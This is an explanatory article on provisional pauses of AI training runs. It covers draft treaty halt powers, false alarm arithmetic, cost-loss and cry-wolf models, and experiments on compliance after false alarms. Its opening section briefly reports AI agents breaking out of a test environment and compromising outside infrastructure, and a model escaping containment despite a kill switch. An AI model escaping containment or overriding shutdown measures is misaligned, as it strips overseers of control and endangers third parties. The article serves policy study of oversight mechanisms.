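# False alarms and limits on repeated provisional pauses in AI training

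## What a provisional pause is and why many will be false alarms

A provisional pause is a temporary stop to the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A regulator or the developer orders it on preliminary evidence that the model may be dangerous. Specialists then check the evidence, after which training resumes or a lasting restriction replaces the pause. Draft international agreements on AI would give new authorities the power to order pauses, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some of its own training in 2026. Because the order comes before specialists have checked the evidence, some pauses will stop training runs that were safe. A single false alarm delays the developer and costs it money. A long series may also make developers, governments and the public less willing to heed the next order, even if it is correct.

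The models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, an automated process adjusts the weights until the model has learned general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes the model further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts each of these processes as a training run, so an order to pause can apply to an existing model that its developer is only refining.

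Frontier training runs are those that produce the most capable models of their day. They take enormous computing power, or compute, which engineers measure by counting the individual calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold over fourteen years. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Developers therefore run thousands of chips at once in large data centres, so a regulator who wants to stop a run knows roughly where to look.

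A pause need not destroy any work, because developers save copies of the weights during a run and can restart from the latest one. During the pause, evaluators test the model and engineers may add safeguards. Waiting until release can be too late, because a model may do harm while its developer is still testing it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence for a pause can be an incident like that one or something weaker, such as a test score. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold in August 2026 partly because tests indicated that a coming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

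Pauses are serial when several in a row apply to the same developer, model line or country. An authority may extend a pause that reaches its end date while the evidence is still unsettled. A new pause can also begin after training has resumed, when new evidence prompts another stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) covers an example of the second kind, in which OpenAI paused again after a model escaped a restricted training environment on September 20. The distinction matters when drafting limits because a rule against long extensions does little if the authority can let a pause expire and issue a new one the next day.

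### Halt powers in the draft agreements

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor them. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it deems the training safe. Because it can pause a whole class of runs, a finding about one model could stop every developer who uses a similar method.

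The clause sets no maximum length for an order, no date for review and no rule on renewal. Renewal would never come up, because a single order can run for years. The clause also sets no standard of evidence beyond "worrisome" and no penalty for an order made in bad faith.

The same draft does limit other powers. The agency's head can change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, the treaty's governing body, approves it. Inspectors can make at most twenty challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at a day's notice) in one country per year, unless the Council agrees on another number. The Council also reviews every "Protective Action", the draft's term for measures such as sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware, and can call for sanctions against a state that misuses one. These provisions set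 no similar limits on pause orders. The closest check is the veto that each Council member holds over the agency's decisions. The United States and China would be the only members at first, so each could presumably lift a pause on a training run by one of its own developers. A developer in France or India would need one of them to take up its case.

MIRI's other version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is no stricter on this point. Its *Article IV* gives an agency called the ISIA the power to pause training in almost the same words, again without a time limit, a renewal rule or a penalty. It does set a deadline for the review before a run. If the agency has not answered within thirty days, the developer may go ahead, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. States may appeal against "excessive delays" in this review, but the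 article provides no appeal against a pause. The text by Scher and colleagues has no thirty-day deadline and requires both American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve a run in writing before it starts.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would instead tie the pause to the findings of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory suggested in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* that signatories, including at least the United States and China, should halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control, with the institutes judging what counts as too close. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the idea further in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The institutes would evaluate models above a compute threshold at intervals during development. If they determined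 that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused.

These recommendations, too, omit how long a pause lasts and how to renew it. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet the duty to pause arises only when they determine that it does. An institute with worrying but incomplete results has reached neither conclusion. The recommendations do not specify whether training continues in the meantime, which is when a provisional pause would matter most.

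Existing laws also often omit how a pause ends. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, but none fully specifies when operation may resume.

### Why a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms

A false alarm is a pause over a suspected danger that turns out not to have existed. Two measures of false alarms have similar names and are often confused. The false positive rate is the share of safe runs that set off an alarm, which matters to an engineer testing the detector. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which is what a developer or minister experiences after receiving repeated pause orders.

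Suppose that an agency reviews 100 training runs, of which 2 are dangerous. Its test catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average the results look like this:

| | Flagged and paused | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Safe runs | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |
| All runs | 11.6 | 88.4 | 100 |

The false positive rate is 10%. The false alarm ratio is 9.8 divided by 11.6, or about 84%. The test is fairly good, and still five pauses in six stop a safe run, simply because there are so many more safe runs to get wrong. In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous runs that the test catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

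false alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

Catching more of the dangerous runs barely reduces the share of pauses that are false alarms, which would still be 83% with a perfect catch rate. Cutting the false positive rate helps far more, but it would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% for half the pauses to be justified. The base rate *p* matters just as much. If 20 of the 100 runs were dangerous, the original test would give 18 true alarms and 8 false ones, so 31% of the pauses would be false alarms.

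The 2% base rate here is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real rate, but it depends partly on the treaty's design. The MIRI draft already bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold its drafters chose because they expect models below it not to be dangerous with current algorithms. The pause power would therefore apply mainly to runs the drafters think are harmless, which makes a high ratio of false alarms likely. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no such ceiling, so its institutes would test the most powerful models, which are presumably dangerous more often. Danger is also more probable when a pause follows an actual breakout than when it follows a routine test.

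Testing a run repeatedly produces more false alarms. If an agency tests a safe run five times during development, and each test has an independent 10% chance of a false flag, the run has a 41% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a feature of a model that triggers a false flag in March is likely to trigger another in April. In the extreme case, where every error repeats, the 98 safe runs would still produce 49 false flags over five rounds, but the same ten or so runs would receive all of them, five each. Their developers would see the repeated pauses as persecution.

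Real tests may be less reliable than the one in the example. Scholefield and colleagues describe the evaluation of AI models as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a test can change the result considerably, and evaluators cannot foresee every way in which a model might cause harm. The researcher Righetti, whom they cite, argues that a model that lacks a dangerous capability in a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that shows the capability is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Treating such a model as dangerous would be a false alarm. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. They prefer compute thresholds as the trigger for a pause, and they want a substantial safety margin wherever evaluations help to set those thresholds.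 Such a margin lowers the risk of missing a dangerous run but stops more safe ones.

The pauses in the example can be worthwhile despite the high false alarm ratio. A flag raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 16%. If a pause reliably prevents the harm, the policy is justified when a missed danger would do more than about 5.4 times as much harm as a needless pause, and a catastrophe would do vastly more than that. But this calculation treats each pause separately, and so assumes that the tenth order will be obeyed as readily as the first, whatever happened in between.

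### How a pause can end

Checking the evidence does not always yield a clear answer, and counting pauses as simply right or wrong hides a good deal. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Danger confirmed.** The evaluators find that the model had the suspected capability or tendency, and a longer restriction may follow.
- **Danger absent.** The evaluators find an innocent explanation, such as a faulty test. Only this outcome is a false alarm in the strict sense.
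- **Unconfirmed.** Time or evidence runs out before anyone can settle the matter.
- **Danger removed during the pause.** The model was dangerous when the order came, and the developer fixed the problem before training resumed.

To the public, a pause that removed a danger can look just like a false alarm, because training stops and starts again and no harm follows. No one can observe what the model would have done without the pause, so it is hard to show that the pause helped. The developer and the authority that ordered the pause are best placed to explain what happened, but the developer would rather say that its model was never dangerous, while the authority has an interest in claiming that it averted a disaster. Publishing proof of the danger might also teach others how to exploit the flaw.

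A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether a pause was a false alarm, although it concerned access to finished models and not training. The American government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals from two of them, citing a method of bypassing their safeguards. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities. It then trained a classifier, a filter that blocked the bypass, and by July 1 the public model was back worldwide. The events of those nineteen days are consistent with either a danger removed or an overreaction to a minor flaw.

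This ambiguity distorts the statistics. Suppose developers in the example above quietly fix half of the truly dangerous runs during the pause. Outsiders then see 0.9 confirmed dangers in 11.6 pauses, and the apparent false alarm ratio rises from 84% to 92%. Errors in the other direction are also possible. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quoted online commenters who suspected after OpenAI's August pause that "paused for safety" might become a convenient story for training runs that were going badly.

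### The possible costs and the proposed limits

Repeated pauses could do harm in four ways. The first and most familiar is lost credibility. Researchers call this a cry-wolf effect when earlier false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, and alarm fatigue when the number of alarms, true or false, does so. Both lower the compliance rate, which is the probability that people follow a warning or order. Second, developers who expect further pauses may deliberately evade them by moving training to another country, splitting it into smaller runs or avoiding tests that could produce unfavorable evidence. Third, a political backlash could end the power to order pauses if legislators come to believe that it slows industry and achieves little. Fourth, a state or company may harass a rival by pressing for one pause after another to hold it back.

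Three remedies would restrict the authority that orders the pauses. A renewal cap limits how often, or for how long in total, the authority may extend a pause. A cooling-off period sets a minimum time between the end of one pause and the start of the next on the same target, which also prevents the authority from letting a pause expire and ordering a new one the next day. An escalating evidence standard requires stronger evidence, or a larger majority of the deciding body, for each further pause. For any of these remedies, drafters would have to decide what counts as the same target when a developer renames a model or starts a new run from old weights. They would also have to decide whether a pause that ended after the danger was removed counts against the authority in the same way as a false alarm.

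## Formal models of how false alarms reduce compliance

### The cost-loss rule and the hundredth alarm

Meteorologists have long used the cost-loss rule to decide when a forecast justifies protective action. Acting costs C whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real and nobody acts, the loss is L. If the probability that the danger is real is *p*, doing nothing costs *p*L on average, so acting is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than C/L. For example, if a pause costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage, an agency should order it when *p* is greater than 1%.

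On the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, the AI researcher Katja Grace applies this reasoning to warnings. If a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, stopping one attack justifies up to ninety-nine false alarms (not a hundred, because the true alarm is also disruptive). People usually warn of bad events that are still unlikely, so most of those events don't happen, even if the warnings are right about the odds. Grace thinks fear of seeming to "cry wolf" keeps people quiet about real risks from AI, and would like warners to be judged by quantitative scores over long track records.

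The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Suppose instead that each false alarm makes 1% of the remaining listeners stop responding permanently. After ninety-nine false alarms, only 37% still respond. If the hundredth alarm is true, responding to the whole series costs about 63C and prevents a loss of only 37C. Even people who know the odds can become complacent. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* describes how several false alarms about an elderly president's dementia lulled its author, although the chance of a new onset was still about 4% a year.

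### Choosing a threshold when compliance varies

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, added imperfect compliance to the cost-loss rule. They first use the fable to illustrate the rule without it. Responding to an alarm costs the village $60, since six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and losing three sheep worth $200 each costs it $600. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, so rational villagers would tolerate nine false alarms in every ten, whereas Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three.

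In the model, a forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability of harm exceeds a threshold *p*<sub>w</sub>, and the compliance rate is *q*. To keep the algebra simple, the forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and action prevents the whole loss. Writing *c* for C/L, the average cost per unit of possible loss is

*J* = 1/2 + *qc*(1 − *p*<sub>w</sub>) − *q*(1 − *p*<sub>w</sub>²)/2.

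The first term is the average loss without warnings. The second is the cost of acting, since warnings go out on a share 1 − *p*<sub>w</sub> of occasions and people heed a share *q* of them. The third is the loss people avoid by acting. If *q* is constant, *J* is lowest at *p*<sub>w</sub> = *c*, which is the ordinary cost-loss rule.

Roulston and Smith then let compliance depend on the threshold, in the simplest way they could: *q* = *p*<sub>w</sub>. A forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance, and one who warns only when certain gets full compliance. With *c* = 0.1, warning at 10% gives *J* = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.99/2, or about 0.46. To find the best threshold, substitute *p*<sub>w</sub> for *q* and set the derivative of *J* to zero:

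*c* − 1/2 − 2*cp*<sub>w</sub> + (3/2)*p*<sub>w</sub>² = 0.

The solution is a threshold of about 59%, almost six times the cost-loss ratio.

| Policy, with C/L = 0.1 | Compliance rate | False alarm ratio | Average cost *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | n/a | n/a | 0.50 |
| Warn at 10% | 10% | 45% | 0.46 |
| Warn at 59% | 59% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Warn at 10%, everyone always complies | 100% | 45% | 0.095 |

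Moving to the higher threshold recovers only about a third of the value lost to distrust, and it means the forecaster no longer warns of a danger with a probability of 50%. As the cost of acting becomes very small compared with the loss, the best threshold approaches 1/√3, or about 58%. The model may therefore explain why Britain's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high if everyone complied.

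The assumption that *q* = *p*<sub>w</sub> is severe because, with evenly spread forecasts, it means that compliance falls to zero once half of all warnings are false. Nobody would still be complying with an agency like the one in the previous section's example, where 84% of pauses were false alarms. Roulston and Smith had no data to support this choice and call the real relationship "poorly understood".

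In the second, more flexible version of the model, compliance is *q* = *p*<sub>w</sub><sup>λ</sup>, where λ measures intolerance of false alarms. Everyone complies at λ = 0, and compliance drops faster as λ rises. The forecast probabilities now follow an exponential distribution, so confident forecasts can be rare. Raising the warning threshold helps most when confident forecasts are common and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and λ near 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, which cuts the average cost by more than half compared with warning at 1%. The greatest possible cut is about 30% with a ratio of 0.1, and almost zero with a ratio of 0.5.

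For rare events and very intolerant users, the gain is below 5%. Such users respond only to near-certain warnings, and near-certain warnings hardly ever occur. Dangerous training runs are presumably rare too, so this is the case that matters for pauses. Suppose that the average probability of danger is 2% and the cost-loss ratio is 0.01. The model then gives these net savings, as a share of the loss that would occur without warnings:

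| Intolerance of false alarms | Warn at 1% | Warn at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 61% | 61% (threshold 1%) |
| Mild (λ = 0.2) | 24% | 26% (threshold 1.6%) |
| Strong (λ = 1) | 0.6% | 1.4% (threshold 3.6%) |

The results vary greatly between rows but change little with the threshold within any row. If the model is even roughly right, an agency that guards against rare catastrophes would gain much more by making people tolerant of false alarms than by waiting for stronger evidence.

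One way to do that is to publish probabilities. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who only says "warning" or "no warning" is guessing users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms, while one who gives a probability can leave the decision to the users. A regulator can't leave the decision to users, because a training run either stops or continues, but it could still attach a probability to each order. If it orders a pause at a stated 5% chance of danger and the model turns out to be safe, that is no evidence of incompetence. Twenty pauses ordered at that probability would allow the kind of scoring that Grace proposes.

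### Trust that changes from one warning to the next

In the cost-loss models, compliance depends on the agency's policy and not on the order of events. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulate a thousand years of flood warnings in which trust varies between 0 and 1. A correct warning raises trust by 0.1, and a false alarm or a missed flood lowers it by 0.1. Trust stays the same when there is neither a flood nor a warning.

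Preparedness is the average of this trust and the community's memory of past floods, which fades with a half-life of about 25 years. If a flood follows a warning, a fully prepared community suffers 20% of the damage it would otherwise have suffered, and a half-prepared one about 45%. In one simulated history, a run of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced trust. The warning of a severe flood in year 452 was correct, but the flood did more damage than in the same history without the trust effect.

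False alarms therefore do harm in this model even when precautions cost nothing. In an earlier version, preparedness depended on memory alone, so a false alarm did no harm if precautions were free. This led to the absurd result that forecasters did best by warning at extremely low probabilities. When the model includes trust, each false alarm has what Sawada and colleagues call an "implicit cost", which is the extra damage in later floods. The best probability threshold for warning rises if a false alarm reduces trust much more than a missed flood does.

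If trust rises after a correct warning by as much as it falls after an error, it declines overall whenever errors outnumber correct warnings. The hundred training runs in the earlier example would produce 1.8 correct pauses, 9.8 false alarms and 0.2 missed dangers, which would lower trust in an agency from 1 (complete trust) to 0.18. A year without warnings would not restore any trust, because in this model only a correct warning does.

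Trust in forecasters matters most in what the paper calls a technological society, where high levees make floods rare. People there have little memory of disaster, so their preparedness depends on whether they believe the forecasters, who seldom get a chance to show that their warnings are accurate. AI regulators are in a similar position to these forecasters because nobody remembers an AI catastrophe.

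The trust rule is the model's weak point. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support it, that trust also depends on things like education, and that researchers still dispute whether the cry-wolf effect exists for weather disasters. They add that in many of their simulations the loss barely changes near the best threshold, so surveys comparing regions under one sensible national policy would find only a weak effect even if false alarms do erode trust.

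### The evacuation game

An agency may also lose compliance because people doubt its motives, whatever its record. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, study this with a game between an authority and a person who may have to leave a building. The game has four steps:

1. There is either a threat or no threat. Both players know how probable a threat is in general.
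2. The authority receives a signal, for instance from a smoke detector, that is correct with probability τ. This is the signal's precision, and both players know it.
3. The authority decides whether to order an evacuation.
4. The evacuee sees the order but not the signal, estimates the probability of a threat, and leaves or stays.

Let *w* be what the evacuee loses by leaving, *d* the harm from being caught in a disaster, and *e* the share of that harm which leaving prevents. The evacuee obeys if the probability of a threat, given the order, is at least *w*/(*ed*). This is the cost-loss rule again, applied to the evacuee's own costs and losses. The authority makes a similar calculation with different numbers, but it also pays a fixed cost for each order, such as the cost of calling out the fire brigade.

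When an evacuation burdens the authority less than it burdens the evacuee, the authority may want people out of the building even after a reassuring signal, while the evacuee would leave only if the order probably followed an alarming one. If the evacuee always obeyed, the authority would order evacuations regardless of the signal, and an order would carry no information. If the evacuee never obeyed, the authority would have no reason to give orders. In equilibrium, the authority always orders an evacuation after an alarming signal and sometimes after a reassuring one, and the evacuee obeys some of the time.

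The paper's numerical example does not produce this outcome. It sets the general probability of a threat at 0.05%, but with the costs it uses, the evacuee should leave whenever that probability exceeds 0.0135%, and so would obey even a meaningless order. The effect does appear if the probability is 0.013% and the other values stay the same. In both cases, a lost day costs the worker $200 and the employer $100, the harm costs $1.5 million, each order costs $20, and evacuation prevents 99% of the harm. The table compares two remedies, a costlier order and a better detector.

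| | How often the authority gives an order | Orders obeyed | Needless evacuations, as a share of safe occasions | Real threats in which the worker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 60% accurate, order costs $20 | 90% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| Signal 60% accurate, order costs $30 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Signal 70% accurate, order costs $20 | 30% | 100% | 30% | 70% |

Raising the cost of an order by $10 is enough to stop the authority from ordering evacuations after reassuring signals, and workers then obey every order. But the detector still misses 40% of threats, and the authority no longer makes up for those misses with extra evacuations, so slightly fewer workers escape a real disaster than before. A better detector also removes the temptation to give unfounded orders, because its reassuring signals are more reliable, and it detects more threats. Rigos and colleagues therefore recommend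 investing in detection and call costlier orders "wasteful". Like costlier orders, limits on repeated pauses can make an agency more believable, but they don't improve its tests.

The condition for low compliance fits AI pauses well, since a delay hurts the developer far more than it hurts the agency. Compliance in the game is low because the evacuee understands the authority's incentives, not because of earlier false alarms, so an agency with a reputation for being too quick to order pauses could meet resistance to its first order.

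*Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) models a public agency that issues repeated warnings and wants people to heed the later ones too. The agency sometimes plays down a threat when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates when its reputation is high. It reports everything it knows only when its reputation is between the two. If a string of false alarms had damaged its reputation, a pause agency might therefore keep quiet about a danger that its own tests had found.

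### Warnings between rival AI labs

Unlike evacuees, an AI lab often hears about dangers from a competitor that would benefit if it slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning from its rival has to consider that the rival may be exaggerating the risk.

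The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). Both labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. This can happen without any previous false alarms, so a perfect warning record would not solve the problem.

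The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in all shared evidence by sharing only the evidence that makes a danger look severe. In the earlier example, a single flag raised the probability of danger from 2% to 16%. Suppose a lab runs ten such tests, with independent errors, and reports only that at least one raised a flag. A safe model would trigger at least one flag 65% of the time, so a rival that knows about this practice should raise its estimate from 2% to only 3%.

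The paper concludes that a warning is as credible as possible only if the lab that receives it is itself close to verifying the evidence. This favours pause orders that come with test methods and full results, including reassuring ones. But full disclosure may be hard to arrange because the evidence can reveal trade secrets.

A confirmed danger may not repair compliance between rivals either, although a correct warning restores trust in the flood model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence and includes a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger to everyone. Players then think catastrophe is more likely, but each still stands to lose nearly everything by coming second. The race therefore continues as before, or speeds up under some beliefs about the rival. A warning shot slows the race only if it leads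 governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the risks they create.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a model of two firms in which faster detection of cheating can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only once detection is very fast. The outcome also depends on how far each firm trusts the other to be rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. Apparently the same model, by Fudenberg and Koh, appears in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which notes that firms in the model cannot restart after stopping. Provisional pauses end, so each firm would also have to trust the other not to restart early.

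### From advice to orders

Almost all these models describe advice, or orders that people can ignore without punishment. A treaty pause is backed by sanctions, which changes the condition for obeying in the evacuation game. A developer that expects a penalty *F* for defying the order obeys when the probability of danger is at least (*w* − *F*)/(*ed*). Once the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the pause, the developer obeys even if it is certain that the model is safe, so its opinion of the agency's record no longer affects its decision.

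But governments have to impose the penalty, and they also judge the agency by its record. Under the MIRI draft, two of them also hold vetoes. For a treaty, then, *q* has to include the willingness to obey orders, to pay for the inspectors and evaluators, and to remain in the regime, not just the chance that a developer obeys today's order. If each of these three had an independent 90% chance of holding, *q* would be about 73%.

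De Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang (2021), in *Informing the Public About a Pandemic*, also find that a government has an incentive to play down or exaggerate danger, even when its measures are compulsory. They model a government that wants the public to comply with confinement measures, which are more like a pause order than a storm warning is.

Partial compliance also helps less in a race between AI labs than in a flood. If half the households in a town heed a flood warning, the town gets roughly half the benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the risk their speed creates. In an illustrative calibration, the racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and a common rule on how much research they may do extends it to 69 months. In the model, restraint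 by one lab alone doesn't slow the race at all, because the others gain as much from speed as before. By this reasoning, a regime that lost one major power could lose much of its value at once, whereas the cost-loss models would predict a gradual decline.

The cost-loss rule can take account of such a collapse. Suppose that each false alarm carries a probability *h* that a major power leaves, and that its departure would destroy a regime worth *V*. A pause is then justified when

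*p* > (C + *hV*) / (L + *hV*).

Suppose a catastrophe does a hundred times as much harm as a pause, as in Grace's argument, and the regime will prevent one more such catastrophe if it survives, so *V* equals L. With no risk of departure, the agency should order a pause when the probability of danger reaches 1%. If each false alarm carries a 1% risk of departure, the threshold doubles to 2%, and the agency should still act on weak evidence. If the risk is 10%, the threshold rises to 10%, and most of the ninety-nine false alarms that a 1% threshold allows for each real danger are no longer worth it. None of these models includes an estimate of *h*, the risk of departure per false alarm.

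## Laboratory experiments on repeated false alarms

The models above required an assumption about how quickly false alarms reduce compliance. Psychologists and economists have measured this in the laboratory by giving people a series of warnings, some of them false, and recording whether they respond. The experimenters usually choose at random who receives the less reliable warnings, so they can be fairly confident that the difference in reliability caused any difference in behaviour.

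### Threatened shocks and cockpit alarms

The psychologist Breznitz threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock, cancelled the shock, and then threatened them again. Every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Breznitz described the experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984), which gave research on this effect its name.

In some of the experiments, three warnings over three minutes led up to the shock, and subjects could protect themselves at any time before it came. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began, so they had already made the effort if the experimenter cancelled the shock during the third. A developer that has already stopped its training run is in a similar position when an agency withdraws a pause order late.

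Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. Mackie (2023) cites Breznitz's work in a briefing note, *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, and advises that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false. Explanations can also make people more willing to accept repeated false alarms, but Mackie adds that warnings with a high false alarm ratio still become less effective over time.

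Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with aircraft cockpit alarms. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993) reports that about 90% of the students responded at a rate close to the share of alarms that were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none. More urgent alarms changed the response rates only modestly.

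Probability matching is a poor strategy because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms also responds to only a quarter of the real dangers, whereas under the cost-loss rule they would respond to all of the alarms or none. But compliance falls much less under probability matching than Roulston and Smith's first model assumes, where it reaches zero once half of all warnings are false. If people matched probabilities, they would still obey 16% of the orders from an agency whose pauses were false alarms 84% of the time.

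Matching also weakens the case for waiting for stronger evidence. In that model, warnings issued above a threshold *p*<sub>w</sub> come true (1 + *p*<sub>w</sub>)/2 of the time on average, so people who match comply at that rate. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1, the best threshold is about 37% instead of 59%. Raising the threshold from 10% to 37% reduces the average cost from 0.28 to 0.25, which recovers only about a sixth of the value lost to distrust.

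False alarms may matter less when responding takes little effort. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites driving-simulator studies in which warnings helped people brake sooner even with a false alarm rate above 20%. Braking takes little effort, but stopping a training run is expensive.

### Probabilities and flat recommendations

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested whether the wording of a warning affects how well people keep heeding it after errors. They divided 240 students into eight groups of 30, and each student played 100 rounds of a game. In every round, the player either paid a fixed cost (25 tokens in four groups, 75 in the other four) or risked losing 100 tokens.

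Players knew that the probability of the loss changed from round to round but averaged 50%. Without further information, they did best by paying when the cost was 25 and taking the risk when it was 75. Bolton and Katok call this the "status quo" action and its opposite the "siren" action. At each cost level, one group saw the probability for the round, another received a recommendation such as "take the risk", a third received both and a fourth received neither. The recommendation followed the cost-loss rule, so a perfectly rational player would have done equally well with either kind of forecast. The table gives the share of rounds in which players chose the better action.

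| Information | Status quo better, cost 75 | Status quo better, cost 25 | Siren better, cost 75 | Siren better, cost 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77% | 70% | 22% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 87% | 62% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

A pause order is most like a siren forecast at a cost of 75, because the player would normally take the risk and the forecast is a reason to pay for safety instead. Players paid in 88% of these rounds when they saw the probability, but in only 62% when they saw just the recommendation. Recommendations worked better when they supported what players would have done anyway. Showing players both the probability and the recommendation kept most of the advantage of each.

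Past errors explain part of the difference. Each earlier error reduced the odds that a player would follow a siren forecast by about 7% for players who saw probabilities and about 10% for those who saw only recommendations. Ten errors alone would reduce the odds to about half their original value in the first group and a third in the second. Practice raised the odds by about 2.5% per round. With errors in roughly three rounds out of ten, practice approximately offsets the effect of the errors for players who saw probabilities, but not for those who saw only recommendations.

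Errors did not reduce compliance with status quo forecasts. Bolton and Katok's explanation is that players who lose faith in the forecasts do what they would have done without them. A developer who lost faith in the agency would presumably continue training.

However, Bolton and Katok count every wrong forecast as a false alarm, including those that favoured taking the risk just before a loss, which most people would call missed alarms. If the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about nine in ten of the errors in the 75-token groups would have been missed alarms. The estimates therefore describe the damage from forecasting errors in general and are weak evidence about needless warnings. The advantage of probabilities shown in the table doesn't depend on this definition of a false alarm.

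A second study, with 118 students and a cost of 75, tested whether explaining the method could replace stating the probability. Half the students learned exactly how the experimenters derived the recommendation. This did not significantly change how often they chose the better action, but it did reduce the effect of errors. Each error lowered the odds of following a siren forecast by about 9% when students saw only a recommendation, 5% when the recommendation was explained and 3% when it came with a probability. Adding the explanation to the probability did not help further. A pause agency that published its method but kept its estimate of the danger secret might therefore lose more compliance after each error than one that published the estimate.

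### Fewer warnings or better information

Roulston and Smith suggested that forecasters could regain compliance by warning less often. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) compared this approach with stating probabilities. Their participants, 354 psychology students, played the manager of a road maintenance company on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%.

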